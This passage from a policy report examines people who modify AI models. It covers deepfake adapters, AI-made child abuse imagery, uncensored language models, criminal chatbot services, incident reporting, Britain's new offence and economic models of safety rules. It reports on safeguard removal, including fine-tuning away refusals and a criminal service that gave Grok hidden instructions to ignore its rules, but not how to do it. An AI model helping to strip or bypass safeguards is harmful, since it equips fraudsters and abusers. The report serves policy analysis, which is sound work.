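The study also gives a better idea than most of how many people are responsible. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. Half the accounts had posted only one model, so the other 1,400 or so had posted 96 per cent of the total. One account had posted 975. By comparison, the low estimate of active modifiers worldwide is about 14,000. A hub could remove most of the supply by acting against a fairly small group, although people can open new accounts.

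A rule based on compute would not cover this group. Some uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised training an adapter in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer can have.

At the time of the study, the specialised hub's rules did not explicitly forbid models of real people made without their consent, as long as the sample images on the page weren't sexual. The hub banned models of real people in May 2025. Anyone who repeated the study there would probably find far fewer such models, but couldn't tell whether people had stopped making them or had moved to places that researchers can't search.

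### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view and assess images of child sexual abuse so that it can get them removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic depictions of abuse in 2025. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that this was 14 per cent more than the year before.

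All of the growth was in video. The charity found 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. If the total of 8,029 includes those videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Both changes are weak evidence about modification. Better video generators could explain the increase even if nobody had modified them, and the counts also depend on which sites analysts search and what the public reports to them.

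AI-made images still appear in a small share of the charity's reports. It received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It confirmed 311,610 reports of child abuse material of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 630 involved realistic AI-made imagery.

The newest figures come from a service that lets British children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, children submitted 420 reports in which they believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained material that met the legal definition of child abuse imagery. The figures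 rely on the children's belief that images were fake and don't show how the images were made. Some could have come from "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from photographs. A classmate who uses such an app hasn't modified a model, although the company behind the app may have.

The strongest evidence about modification comes from the places where offenders exchange models for making child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models available on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others reproduced those of child actors or young athletes. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Some forums ban members who use cloud services for it, because the company running the service might identify them.

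This is stronger evidence of harm than the study of celebrity models. A model trained on pictures of a known victim is itself a further abuse of that victim, whether or not anyone can trace the images it produces. The harm also clearly depended on the modification, because the original model could not have reproduced that child's likeness.

The charity doesn't report how many of the 8,029 images and videos came from modified models. It could sometimes find out, because an image file may contain metadata listing the model, adapters and software used to make it, but offenders can delete this information. Many also share models through encrypted networks or keep them offline, where analysts can't see them.

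AI-made images are getting harder to recognise. According to Euronews, analysts label an image as AI-made if it has obvious mistakes or the victim says it is fake. Sometimes they can tell only because they know the victim and that the event shown never happened. As the images improve, analysts will probably mistake more of them for photographs, so the number recorded as AI-made could fall even if the problem is growing.

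The specialised hub that Hawkins and colleagues studied reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and was removing roughly 5 to 10 such models a month. The researchers found no models on the hub designed to produce photorealistic images of children. The hub enforced its rules on images of children much better than its rules on images of adults, which suggests that its failure to act on deepfakes of women was partly a matter of policy.

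### Language models with weakened safeguards

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) provides the most direct count of language models with weakened safeguards. It examined 8,608 repositories of modified open-weight models. More than half of the repositories held copies packaged to run on home computers, so the number of distinct models is well below 8,608. In tests on a sample, the modified models complied with far more unsafe requests than the originals did.

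These models do what their makers advertise, but that doesn't show that anyone has been harmed. People who write violent fiction, study extremist propaganda or are tired of chatbots declining harmless questions also want a model that won't refuse. Unlike the image adapters, whose file names often identify a likely victim, a language model that answers everything gives no clue about who might be harmed.

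In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues studied 212 criminal services built on language models, which helped customers write, for example, malicious code or fraudulent emails. Some operators used models that had no safeguards, while others used commercial models with prompts that bypassed the safeguards.

In a June 2025 report, the security company Cato Networks concluded that one chatbot sold to criminals ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and another ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The operator of the Grok version had added hidden instructions to make the model ignore its usual rules. That operator is a modifier under Williams and colleagues' broad definition but not under the narrower one that hubs use.

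A regulator who counted criminal chatbot services as evidence about people who modify models would therefore include many people whom a rule on fine-tuning wouldn't affect. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that some sellers of these chatbots take customers' money and deliver nothing.

It is also hard to show that a modified language model made much difference to a crime. A gang that uses one to write fraudulent emails, for example, could probably have got similar emails from an unmodified model by pretending to be a business writing to its customers. The modification would matter more if the gang needed help that unmodified models reliably refuse to give, such as help with a weapon, but investigators have not shown in any public case of that kind that a modified model was essential.

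OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of criminals and state-backed groups they have caught misusing their closed models. Nobody has similar records for an open-weight model running on a private computer. A list of known cases will therefore underrepresent modified open models relative to unmodified commercial ones, even if criminals use both equally.

### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, consists largely of news reports. In 2025 its standard record listed the date, a description, the system's alleged developer, whoever allegedly deployed it and the people harmed. Newer records could also name the system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find news articles about incidents and sort them by type of harm,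 severity and industry.

Neither had a standard field for whether someone had modified the model. An entry on a fake image might list Stable Diffusion as the system, Stability AI as the developer, and the deployer as unknown. A reader couldn't tell whether the image was made with the original model alone or with an adapter trained on the victim's face. Adding a field would help only a little, because news reports rarely identify the model, and most entries would have to be marked "unknown".

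Reporting laws require better information, but mainly from developers of the most powerful models. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the code of practice that many of them have signed, these reports should identify the model involved and describe the chain of events that led to the harm. Providers should also tell modifiers and other outsiders how to report incidents to them. A provider that receives such a report could find out whether its model had been modified, but someone who misuses a modified model is unlikely to send one.

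California requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One category, aimed at theft and tampering, covers unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If a developer has published the weights under a licence that allows changes, a modifier who makes the model dangerous has probably not done anything unauthorised. The incident might still count if it caused a catastrophe. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it too applies to developers of frontier models.

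None of these duties would cover the models most clearly linked to harm. The image generators that people adapt to make deepfakes are much too small for the frontier laws, which address large-scale harm, not fake pornography of one person. A regulator who relied on mandatory reports could receive none about modified models even while hotlines received hundreds about fake images.

### What an absence of cases would prove

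An absence of cases can be strong evidence if investigators have looked properly. Suppose that they trace 3,000 incidents, drawn at random from all AI incidents, and find that none involved a modified model. If the true share of incidents with modified models is p, the chance of finding none in n incidents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would make such a result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

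**p = 3 ÷ n**

This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 traced incidents, the true share is probably below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

The rule works only for incidents in which investigators could have found a modified model if there had been one. If they identified the exact model in only 60 of the 3,000 incidents, n is 60 and the upper limit is 5 per cent, fifty times higher. As far as the records show, any number of the other 2,940, from none to all, could have involved a modified model.

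Even the 5 per cent limit is unreliable, because the 60 traced incidents wouldn't be a random sample. Investigators can usually trace an incident more easily if it involved a commercial chatbot, whose operator keeps logs. Suppose that 100 of the 3,000 incidents, or 3.3 per cent, involved modified models, and that investigators have only a 0.5 per cent chance of tracing each one. They trace 4 per cent of the other 2,900, or 116 incidents. The chance that they trace none of the 100 is about 60 per cent. In that case, the rule of three would set the limit at 3 ÷ 116, or 2.6 per cent, which is below the true 3.3 per cent.

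Imperfect tests have a similar effect. If investigators recognise a modified model only half the time, the limit calculated from 3,000 traced incidents doubles to 0.2 per cent. Modified models could also cause a small share of incidents but much of the harm, since a single disaster could do more damage than all the other incidents combined.

The number of known cases of harm traced to modified models is informative only if someone also reports how many incidents investigators examined, in how many they identified the model, and how they chose which incidents to trace.

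### The British offence

Britain has acted on the evidence about child sexual abuse images by outlawing tools made or adapted to create them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, which it calls a "CSA image-generator". The definition covers programs, electronic files and services, so it includes an adapter as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

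The offence is law but was not in force in late August 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and most of it takes effect only on dates that a minister sets. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that other parts of the Act were left to start after the first set of provisions. On 25 August the official text still marked the section on image generators as "prospective", and no start date for it is publicly known.

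A related offence, in section 99 of the Act, seems to be further along. It covers tools for making fake intimate images, and in October the Home Office published guidance on it for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

In a May 2026 factsheet on the Act, the government cites as evidence the IWF's figures of more than 15,000 AI-made images and videos assessed in 2024 and 2025, the rise in videos, and an anonymous web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims. According to the factsheet, offenders train models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and make significant profits by selling the models. It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute the images, but not the models.

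The factsheet doesn't estimate how many people make these models, how many of the 15,000 images and videos came from them, or how many offenders the new law would deter. Justifying a general duty on modifiers would require all of those figures under the cost-benefit test described earlier. Justifying this offence takes much less evidence because it places almost no burden on honest modifiers. A hospital that fine-tunes a medical model, for example, has no forms to fill in or tests to run. Even if the offence prevents only a small part of the harm, the benefit could easily exceed the burden.

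A ban on having or selling models that can make abuse images may deter few people, since anyone who uses one to make such images already risks prison. Its main practical value is probably that police could charge someone who has or sells a model even if they can't find any images it produced. Prosecutors wouldn't need to link a particular image to a particular model, which is the hardest part to prove.

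The offence depends on what a model is for, not on its size or the compute used to change it. The government says it won't criminalise AI developers, only offenders who optimise models for this purpose. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it, but people accused of making or adapting one don't have that defence. Hosting companies are protected if they didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly remove it once they find out, so the offence doesn't require a model hub to search for such models.

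A strict ban could prevent researchers from studying the danger. The section has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the communications regulator, Ofcom, but none for research in general. Another part of the Act lets ministers authorise others to carry out tests. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government announcement, says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The factsheet describes permission to possess image generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. To test how easily someone could adapt a new model, a tester would also need permission to adapt it.

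Getting from evidence to a rule took years. The IWF found a guide to building such models in May 2023. The government announced the offence in February 2025, Parliament passed it in April 2026, and it was still not in force that August. This was an unusually easy case because the harm was severe and the models had almost no legitimate use. A government that plans to wait for evidence before regulating other modifiers should expect the rule to take at least as long.

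Other governments have been slower. The EU is negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to produce child abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, was still pressing for such a ban in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*. According to the foundation, the United States had no federal law explicitly against these models in March 2026.

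The British approach would be much harder to apply to language models with weakened safeguards. A model trained to produce child abuse images has an obvious purpose, but one that never refuses is as useful to a novelist as to a fraudster. To ban it, a government would have to prove what its maker intended or decide that the harm justifies taking it away from everyone. There is too little evidence of harm so far to support a general ban.

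## What rules would do to modifiers and to safety

Even if modified models cause serious harm, a duty on modifiers makes sense only if it prevents enough of that harm to justify its cost. No government is known to have measured the effect of such a duty. The best available evidence comes from economic theory, forecasts of compliance costs and studies of how an earlier law affected other small software developers.

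### How a safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a safety rule could make a product less safe. The game has two firms, a producer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one market, such as hospitals.

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, and the firms agree on how to share the revenue. The producer then chooses how safe to make the model. The specialist sees how safe it is and decides whether to make it safer. Either firm can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

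In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The producer brings safety to level s₀, and the final level is s₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the producer keeps a share δ of that revenue. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm.

**Producer's profit = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²**

**Specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²**

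The squared terms make each improvement cost more than the last. A rule sets a minimum for s₀, s₁ or both. Penalties are strict enough that a firm either complies or leaves.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

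Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is below the 0.50 it already reaches. The producer can then stop investing, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.40 by itself. The producer earns 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than before. Total safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The specialist does more work for less revenue, and its profit drops to 0.04. It stays in the market because leaving would earn it nothing.

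The table applies the same equations to other rules.

| Rule | Producer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Final product must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Producer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
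| Producer must reach 0.50, final product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. The producer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business. With suitable minimum safety requirements for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than without a rule.

The firms can't get that result just by promising each other that they will do more. Once the producer has invested, the specialist earns more by breaking its promise, and the producer knows this in advance. A rule that binds both firms makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

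A rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that it sets a minimum no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached anyway. In the example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one above 0.50 raises safety unless it is so high that the firms give up. A regulator therefore has to know how safe modified models already are before choosing a minimum.

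A June 2025 version of the paper extends the result to firms that invest in both safety and performance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this squared form, a rule on the producer alone never backfires, but there is always some weak rule on the specialist that does if both firms would have invested in both qualities without a rule.

### How well the model fits modifiers

In the model, the specialist can add safety but never remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can make an AI model less safe, especially when its weights are open. Their model therefore fits a company that builds software for summarising doctors' notes much better than it fits someone who trains an AI model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It also leaves out a benefit of regulating the specialist, which is that rules could prevent accidental damage to safeguards.

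The producer also has to share in the specialist's revenue. That is roughly true of a company that sells access to its model, but the developer of an open-weight model earns nothing from most of the people who modify it. If the producer's share in the example were 10 per cent instead of half, a weak rule would at worst lower safety from 0.50 to 0.475. With no share, the producer wouldn't invest in safety whether or not there was a rule. Real developers of open-weight models do test them, so they must have reasons that the economic model omits, such as protecting their reputation.

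Firms might also change their contract in response to a rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated three ways of bargaining over revenue and found that rules could backfire under all three. But the damage can be small. In their worked example, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. If the firms chose the split that maximised their joint profit, the floor of 0.40 would no longer lower safety at all. They would cut the producer's share to just under 40 per cent, and the producer would no longer have a reason to stop investing. Under the same equations, no floor could then push safety below about 0.44.

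The proofs cover one specialist, while a popular model has thousands of modifiers and many customers who use it unchanged. Suppose one country required hospitals' suppliers to test their products. If the developer did less safety work as a result, it would give all its other customers a worse model too. This probably makes the effect weaker for large developers, though Laufer and colleagues leave competition between specialists to later research.

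A regulator could test for the backfiring effect when a new rule binds only the companies that adapt models. Researchers could run the same safety tests on the original developers' models before and after the rule, and compare models sold mainly into regulated industries with those sold elsewhere. They could also read supply contracts to see whether responsibility for testing had moved to the companies that adapt the models. If the original developers' test results and safety spending held steady, the effect would be a minor concern.

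In the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or support any particular legal tool. He compares regulating only specialists to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) advises policymakers to ask which single company is best placed to prevent a harm. Laufer thinks that question misses the point. It is still a sensible way to begin, since a duty achieves nothing if whoever holds it can't carry it out. But a regulator who decides that the modifier is best placed also needs to consider what the original developer will then stop doing.

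### A model that finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which several firms compete to sell products built on one provider's language model. The provider invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before deciding how much to sell. When something goes wrong, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the firm, not the provider, bears the cost. The provider still has some reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

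Both kinds of safety training reduce accidents, but a firm's own data fits its task better. If a firm collects k training examples and the provider collects n, the firm's model is as safe as if it had

**Effective examples = k + (n + 1)^ρ**

where ρ determines how useful the provider's general data is for that firm. If ρ were 0.5, a million examples from the provider would be worth about a thousand of the firm's own. But the provider's examples help every firm at once, while each firm's examples help only itself.

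In this market, a minimum standard raises investment in safety whether it applies to the provider or to the firms, and weak standards don't backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simpler cost formula and to the fact that they didn't directly model competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues did simulate some bargaining, but only over a revenue share that the firms fix before anyone invests. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, so it can charge more for a safer model.

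Neither model uses data from real firms, so they can't show how likely a weak rule is to backfire. In both models, the provider may invest too little in safety without a rule because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that work, and a standard that applies to the provider raises safety. A standard can also be too strict in both models. In Tsoy's, strict standards cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. These results favour including original developers in any rule on modifiers, at least for everyday errors. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

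*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models two competing firms that pay a provider to fine-tune its AI model on their data. In that model, policies that strengthen competition over quality, such as stopping firms from exaggerating what their products can do, always benefit consumers and raise the provider's profits, but they lower the profits of the firms that fine-tune. Requiring modifiers to publish safety-test results might have a similar effect if customers treated safety as part of quality. Modifiers would then lose profit on top of the cost of the tests, and some of the gain would go to the original developer.

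These models also leave out what happens in politics after a rule takes effect. According to *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a weak rule may make stronger ones easier to pass, or it may let legislators say they have already dealt with the problem. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either view.

### What compliance might cost

The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from the debate over the EU's AI Act. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and medical care. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

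Andrea Renda and colleagues' study for the Commission gave a higher figure, about €29,000, for a firm that was doing none of the required work already. Making the system accurate and robust accounted for about €10,700 of this, and human oversight for about €7,800. Much of the gap between the two estimates depends on how much of this work a careful firm would do without a law.

Critics put the cost far higher. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That would cut the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million by 40 per cent.

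Nearly all of the €400,000 is the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to check its own work. Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with no such system might spend up to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's study, replied that many firms already have one, as medical device manufacturers must. A firm also sets up the system only once and can use it for several products. Mueller's figure is therefore a plausible upper limit for an inexperienced firm's first product, but a bad estimate of the typical cost.

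These figures are forecasts for finished products, not measurements of what modifiers pay. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't yet contain duties for general-purpose models. A modifier who becomes a provider under the one-third rule has different work to do, and the duties for models with systemic risk could cost far more than €14,500.

The estimates still give a sense of scale. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a duty on all 100,000 modifiers broke even at a cost of $250 each. Even the Commission's lowest figure is more than twenty times that, so duties like those for high-risk systems would be far too expensive to impose on everyone. They might be affordable if they applied only to modifiers whose models a screen had flagged as suspicious. The benefit in the example was about $20,000 per flagged modifier, or $11,000 after paying for the screen. The Commission's lower estimate is below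 both amounts, but its upper estimate is above $11,000.

The same €14,500 bill is also much harder for some modifiers to pay. It would be about 0.3 per cent of the average British AI company's annual AI-related revenue of £4 million. A hobbyist who gives adapters away has no revenue to pay it from, and would probably stop publishing them or publish them anonymously.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

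The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because it applied to a market with huge numbers of small developers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, looking for a change in which apps appeared and disappeared when the law took effect.

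About a third of the apps left the store, and in the following quarters the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left may have had few users, so the fall in new apps probably matters more. Developers can't tell beforehand which apps will become popular, so some of the apps they didn't launch would have succeeded. Janssen and colleagues used an economic model of demand and entry to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

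Modifiers are in a similar position, because many are small and few can predict which of their models people will want. If a rule halved the number of new models on Hugging Face, the hub would gain about 455,000 a year instead of 910,000.

A rule on modifiers might not have so large an effect. The GDPR covered almost any app that handled Europeans' personal data and allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A rule on modifiers could be much narrower. The study also had no comparison group of similar apps that the law clearly did not cover, so other changes may explain part of the fall. For instance, Google tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018.

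Some of the lost apps may also have collected data carelessly, which the law was meant to discourage. Janssen and colleagues don't put a value on the gain in privacy. A study that counted only the models lost after a rule on modifiers would also leave out a possible benefit, since some of those models might have been dangerous.

Other differences suggest that modifiers could be more sensitive to rules than app developers. Many publish models for free, so a small burden may be enough to make them stop. They can also keep modifying models without publishing them, while app developers rarely gain much from making an app they don't publish. A steep fall in uploads after a new rule could therefore mean that people had stopped modifying models, or only that they had stopped publishing them.

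### Whether rules would favour large firms

A common objection to regulating modifiers is that large firms can pay for lawyers and testing but small ones can't. The GDPR provides some evidence for this. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) examined more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. After the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, and a measure of market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained share. But the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, with the effect lasting only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

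Exempting small modifiers or setting a high threshold, as the EU does with its one-third rule, protects nearly all small developers from the cost of compliance, but it also exempts most of the people who remove safeguards. An exemption based on the kind of change would do less damage to safety. It could cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on recipes but not one who deliberately trains away its refusals.

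Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, argues that open development can't work if developers are held responsible for what others do with their models. Writing while California was considering SB 1047, she compares such duties to holding an artist liable for offence caused by someone else's adaptation, or a carmaker for a bombing that used one of its cars. Under such rules, artists and carmakers would release their work only to people they could control. AI developers also build on one another's open-source components, so no single company controls everything that goes into a model or everything that people do with it.

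This is a strong argument against making original developers responsible for every later use, but a much weaker one against duties on modifiers. In both of Howell's examples, the law can still act against the person who made the offensive adaptation or carried out the bombing. If original developers shouldn't be held responsible for a dangerous change, there is more reason to hold the modifier responsible.

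Howell's supporters could reply that a regulator would never find most of these people, many of whom are anonymous or live abroad. But a government can concentrate on the hubs, where a small number of accounts may be responsible for most of the harmful models, as they were for image models of real people. This would still miss models that people share privately.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, by contrast, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people apply AI within a country, but sees structural obstacles to regulating the development of the most advanced systems, which takes place around the world. A government that accepted this view might regulate only the companies that adapt and apply models. Laufer and colleagues expect safety to fall under that arrangement if the standards are weak.

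### Whether leaving modifiers out invites evasion

The main argument for regulating modifiers is that a law covering only original developers would be easy to avoid. A company could stop training just below the legal threshold and have a subsidiary or partner finish the work.

For example, a company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and pass it to a separate firm, which adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. That is slightly less than a third of the original compute, so the second firm doesn't meet the one-third test. Together they have trained a model with 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

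Legislators can close much of this gap without placing duties on all modifiers. They could add together the compute of companies under common ownership. California's SB 53 already combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates to decide whether the developer is large enough for the heaviest duties. Under the AI Act, a company is also a provider if it commissions a model from someone else and sells it under its own name. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold.

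These measures work best against related companies. They are less useful when an independent second firm decides on its own to improve an open-weight model, as Cursor did. Cursor's case isn't evidence of evasion, though, and the argument about subsidiaries so far rests on companies' incentives rather than a documented case.

Regulating modifiers would give them a reason to evade the rules. Someone required to register a modified model could avoid registering by leaving the parent model's name off the new model's page or by claiming to have trained it from scratch. Comparing weights can often expose this, but only if the model is public. The family records on Hugging Face are useful now partly because modifiers lose little by filling them in honestly. If a rule applied to everyone who named a parent model, those records could become less complete, so a government should collect its baseline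 data before announcing the rule.

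## Ways to obtain the missing data, and what they cost

Nobody knows how many people modify AI models without publishing the results, how many modified models have weakened safeguards, or how often such models contribute to harm. A government that wants a baseline before it regulates modifiers needs this data. The table compares seven ways to obtain it.

| Instrument | Who reports | What officials learn | Who escapes | Burden on privacy and small developers |
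|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of modifiers | Every modifier in scope | Names, parent models, kinds of change, intended uses | People who are malicious, anonymous, abroad or unaware of the rule | High; everyone in scope must file |
| Reports by fine-tuning providers | Companies that sell fine-tuning | Numbers of customers and jobs, compute used, parent models | People who use their own machines or rent bare ones | Low if providers give only totals |
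| Parentage and contact fields on hubs | Anyone who uploads a model | Lineage, and a way to reach the maker | Private models, other hubs, people who enter false details | Low for parentage, higher for contact details |
| Modification field in incident reports | Developers, police, hotlines, incident databases | Share of traced incidents that involve modified models | Incidents that nobody reports or traces | Low for modifiers; victims' details need protection |
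| Sample surveys | A random sample of firms or hub accounts | Private modification, staff, costs, testing habits | People who don't reply or don't tell the truth | Low; a few minutes each for a few thousand people |
| Targeted information requests | Named companies | Detailed answers about one model or service | Companies outside the law's reach | Low for small developers; may expose trade secrets |
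| Researcher access to hub logs | Hubs | Active accounts, real downloads, removed models | Everything that happens off the hub | High if raw logs leave the hub, low for totals |

A register would be expensive to run, and the people who matter most would ignore it, although it looks like the most direct way to count modifiers. If 100,000 modifiers registered and an official spent half an hour on each entry, the work would take about 30 full-time staff a year. The EU's AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The register that Williams and colleagues propose would be much smaller, but it would be a poor way to count all modifiers because it would include only those covered by their decision chart. China's lists are also incomplete because they leave out internal use.

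Surveys can reach people who would never register. They could also measure h, the ratio of all modifiers to those who publish on a hub, which hub records can't provide. Suppose a statistical office finds 600 firms that fine-tuned a model in the past year, and 150 of them published one on a hub. For firms, h would be 4, with a margin of error from about 3.5 to 4.6, whereas the earlier estimate had to assume a range of 1.5 to 5. The European Commission sets the questions in the EU's survey of firms by regulation, so it could replace the vague question about modifying AI software with one about fine-tuning. Hobbyists would need a separate household survey, which would have to be very large because so few people fine-tune models.

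Hubs could require everyone who uploads a model to name its parent or declare that it has none. At half a minute for each of the 910,000 models added in a year, this would take uploaders about 7,600 hours in total, and training software already fills in this information for many models. Contact details are more sensitive, because some people have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. EU law requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names and addresses, but most people who upload models aren't selling anything. A hub could keep a working email address private and forward officials' questions to it.

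A hub's logs would show which accounts are active and which models it has removed. Hugging Face has let Longpre and colleagues use its internal download logs, so access is possible when the hub agrees. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data only from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reports 13 million users worldwide, and although the legal test also counts visitors without accounts, the company is probably well below the threshold. As a reasonable compromise, researchers could send their calculations to the hub and receive only totals, so that nobody's download history leaves the company.

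### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can request documents and information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still says its first choice is to hold technical discussions with companies, and that these powers are for cases where discussion isn't enough.

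The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. With the weights of a closed model, testers could fine-tune a copy and measure how easily this removes its safeguards.

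The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

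Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the most detail about the Commission's questions. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. The monitoring question is the most relevant to who modifies models, but the article doesn't mention any question about how many customers fine-tune a model or what they change.

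The Commission could probably ask some providers for those figures. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance of the provider" with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, including the risk from customers who weaken safeguards. The Commission would find it harder to justify asking the provider of a smaller model, whose duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

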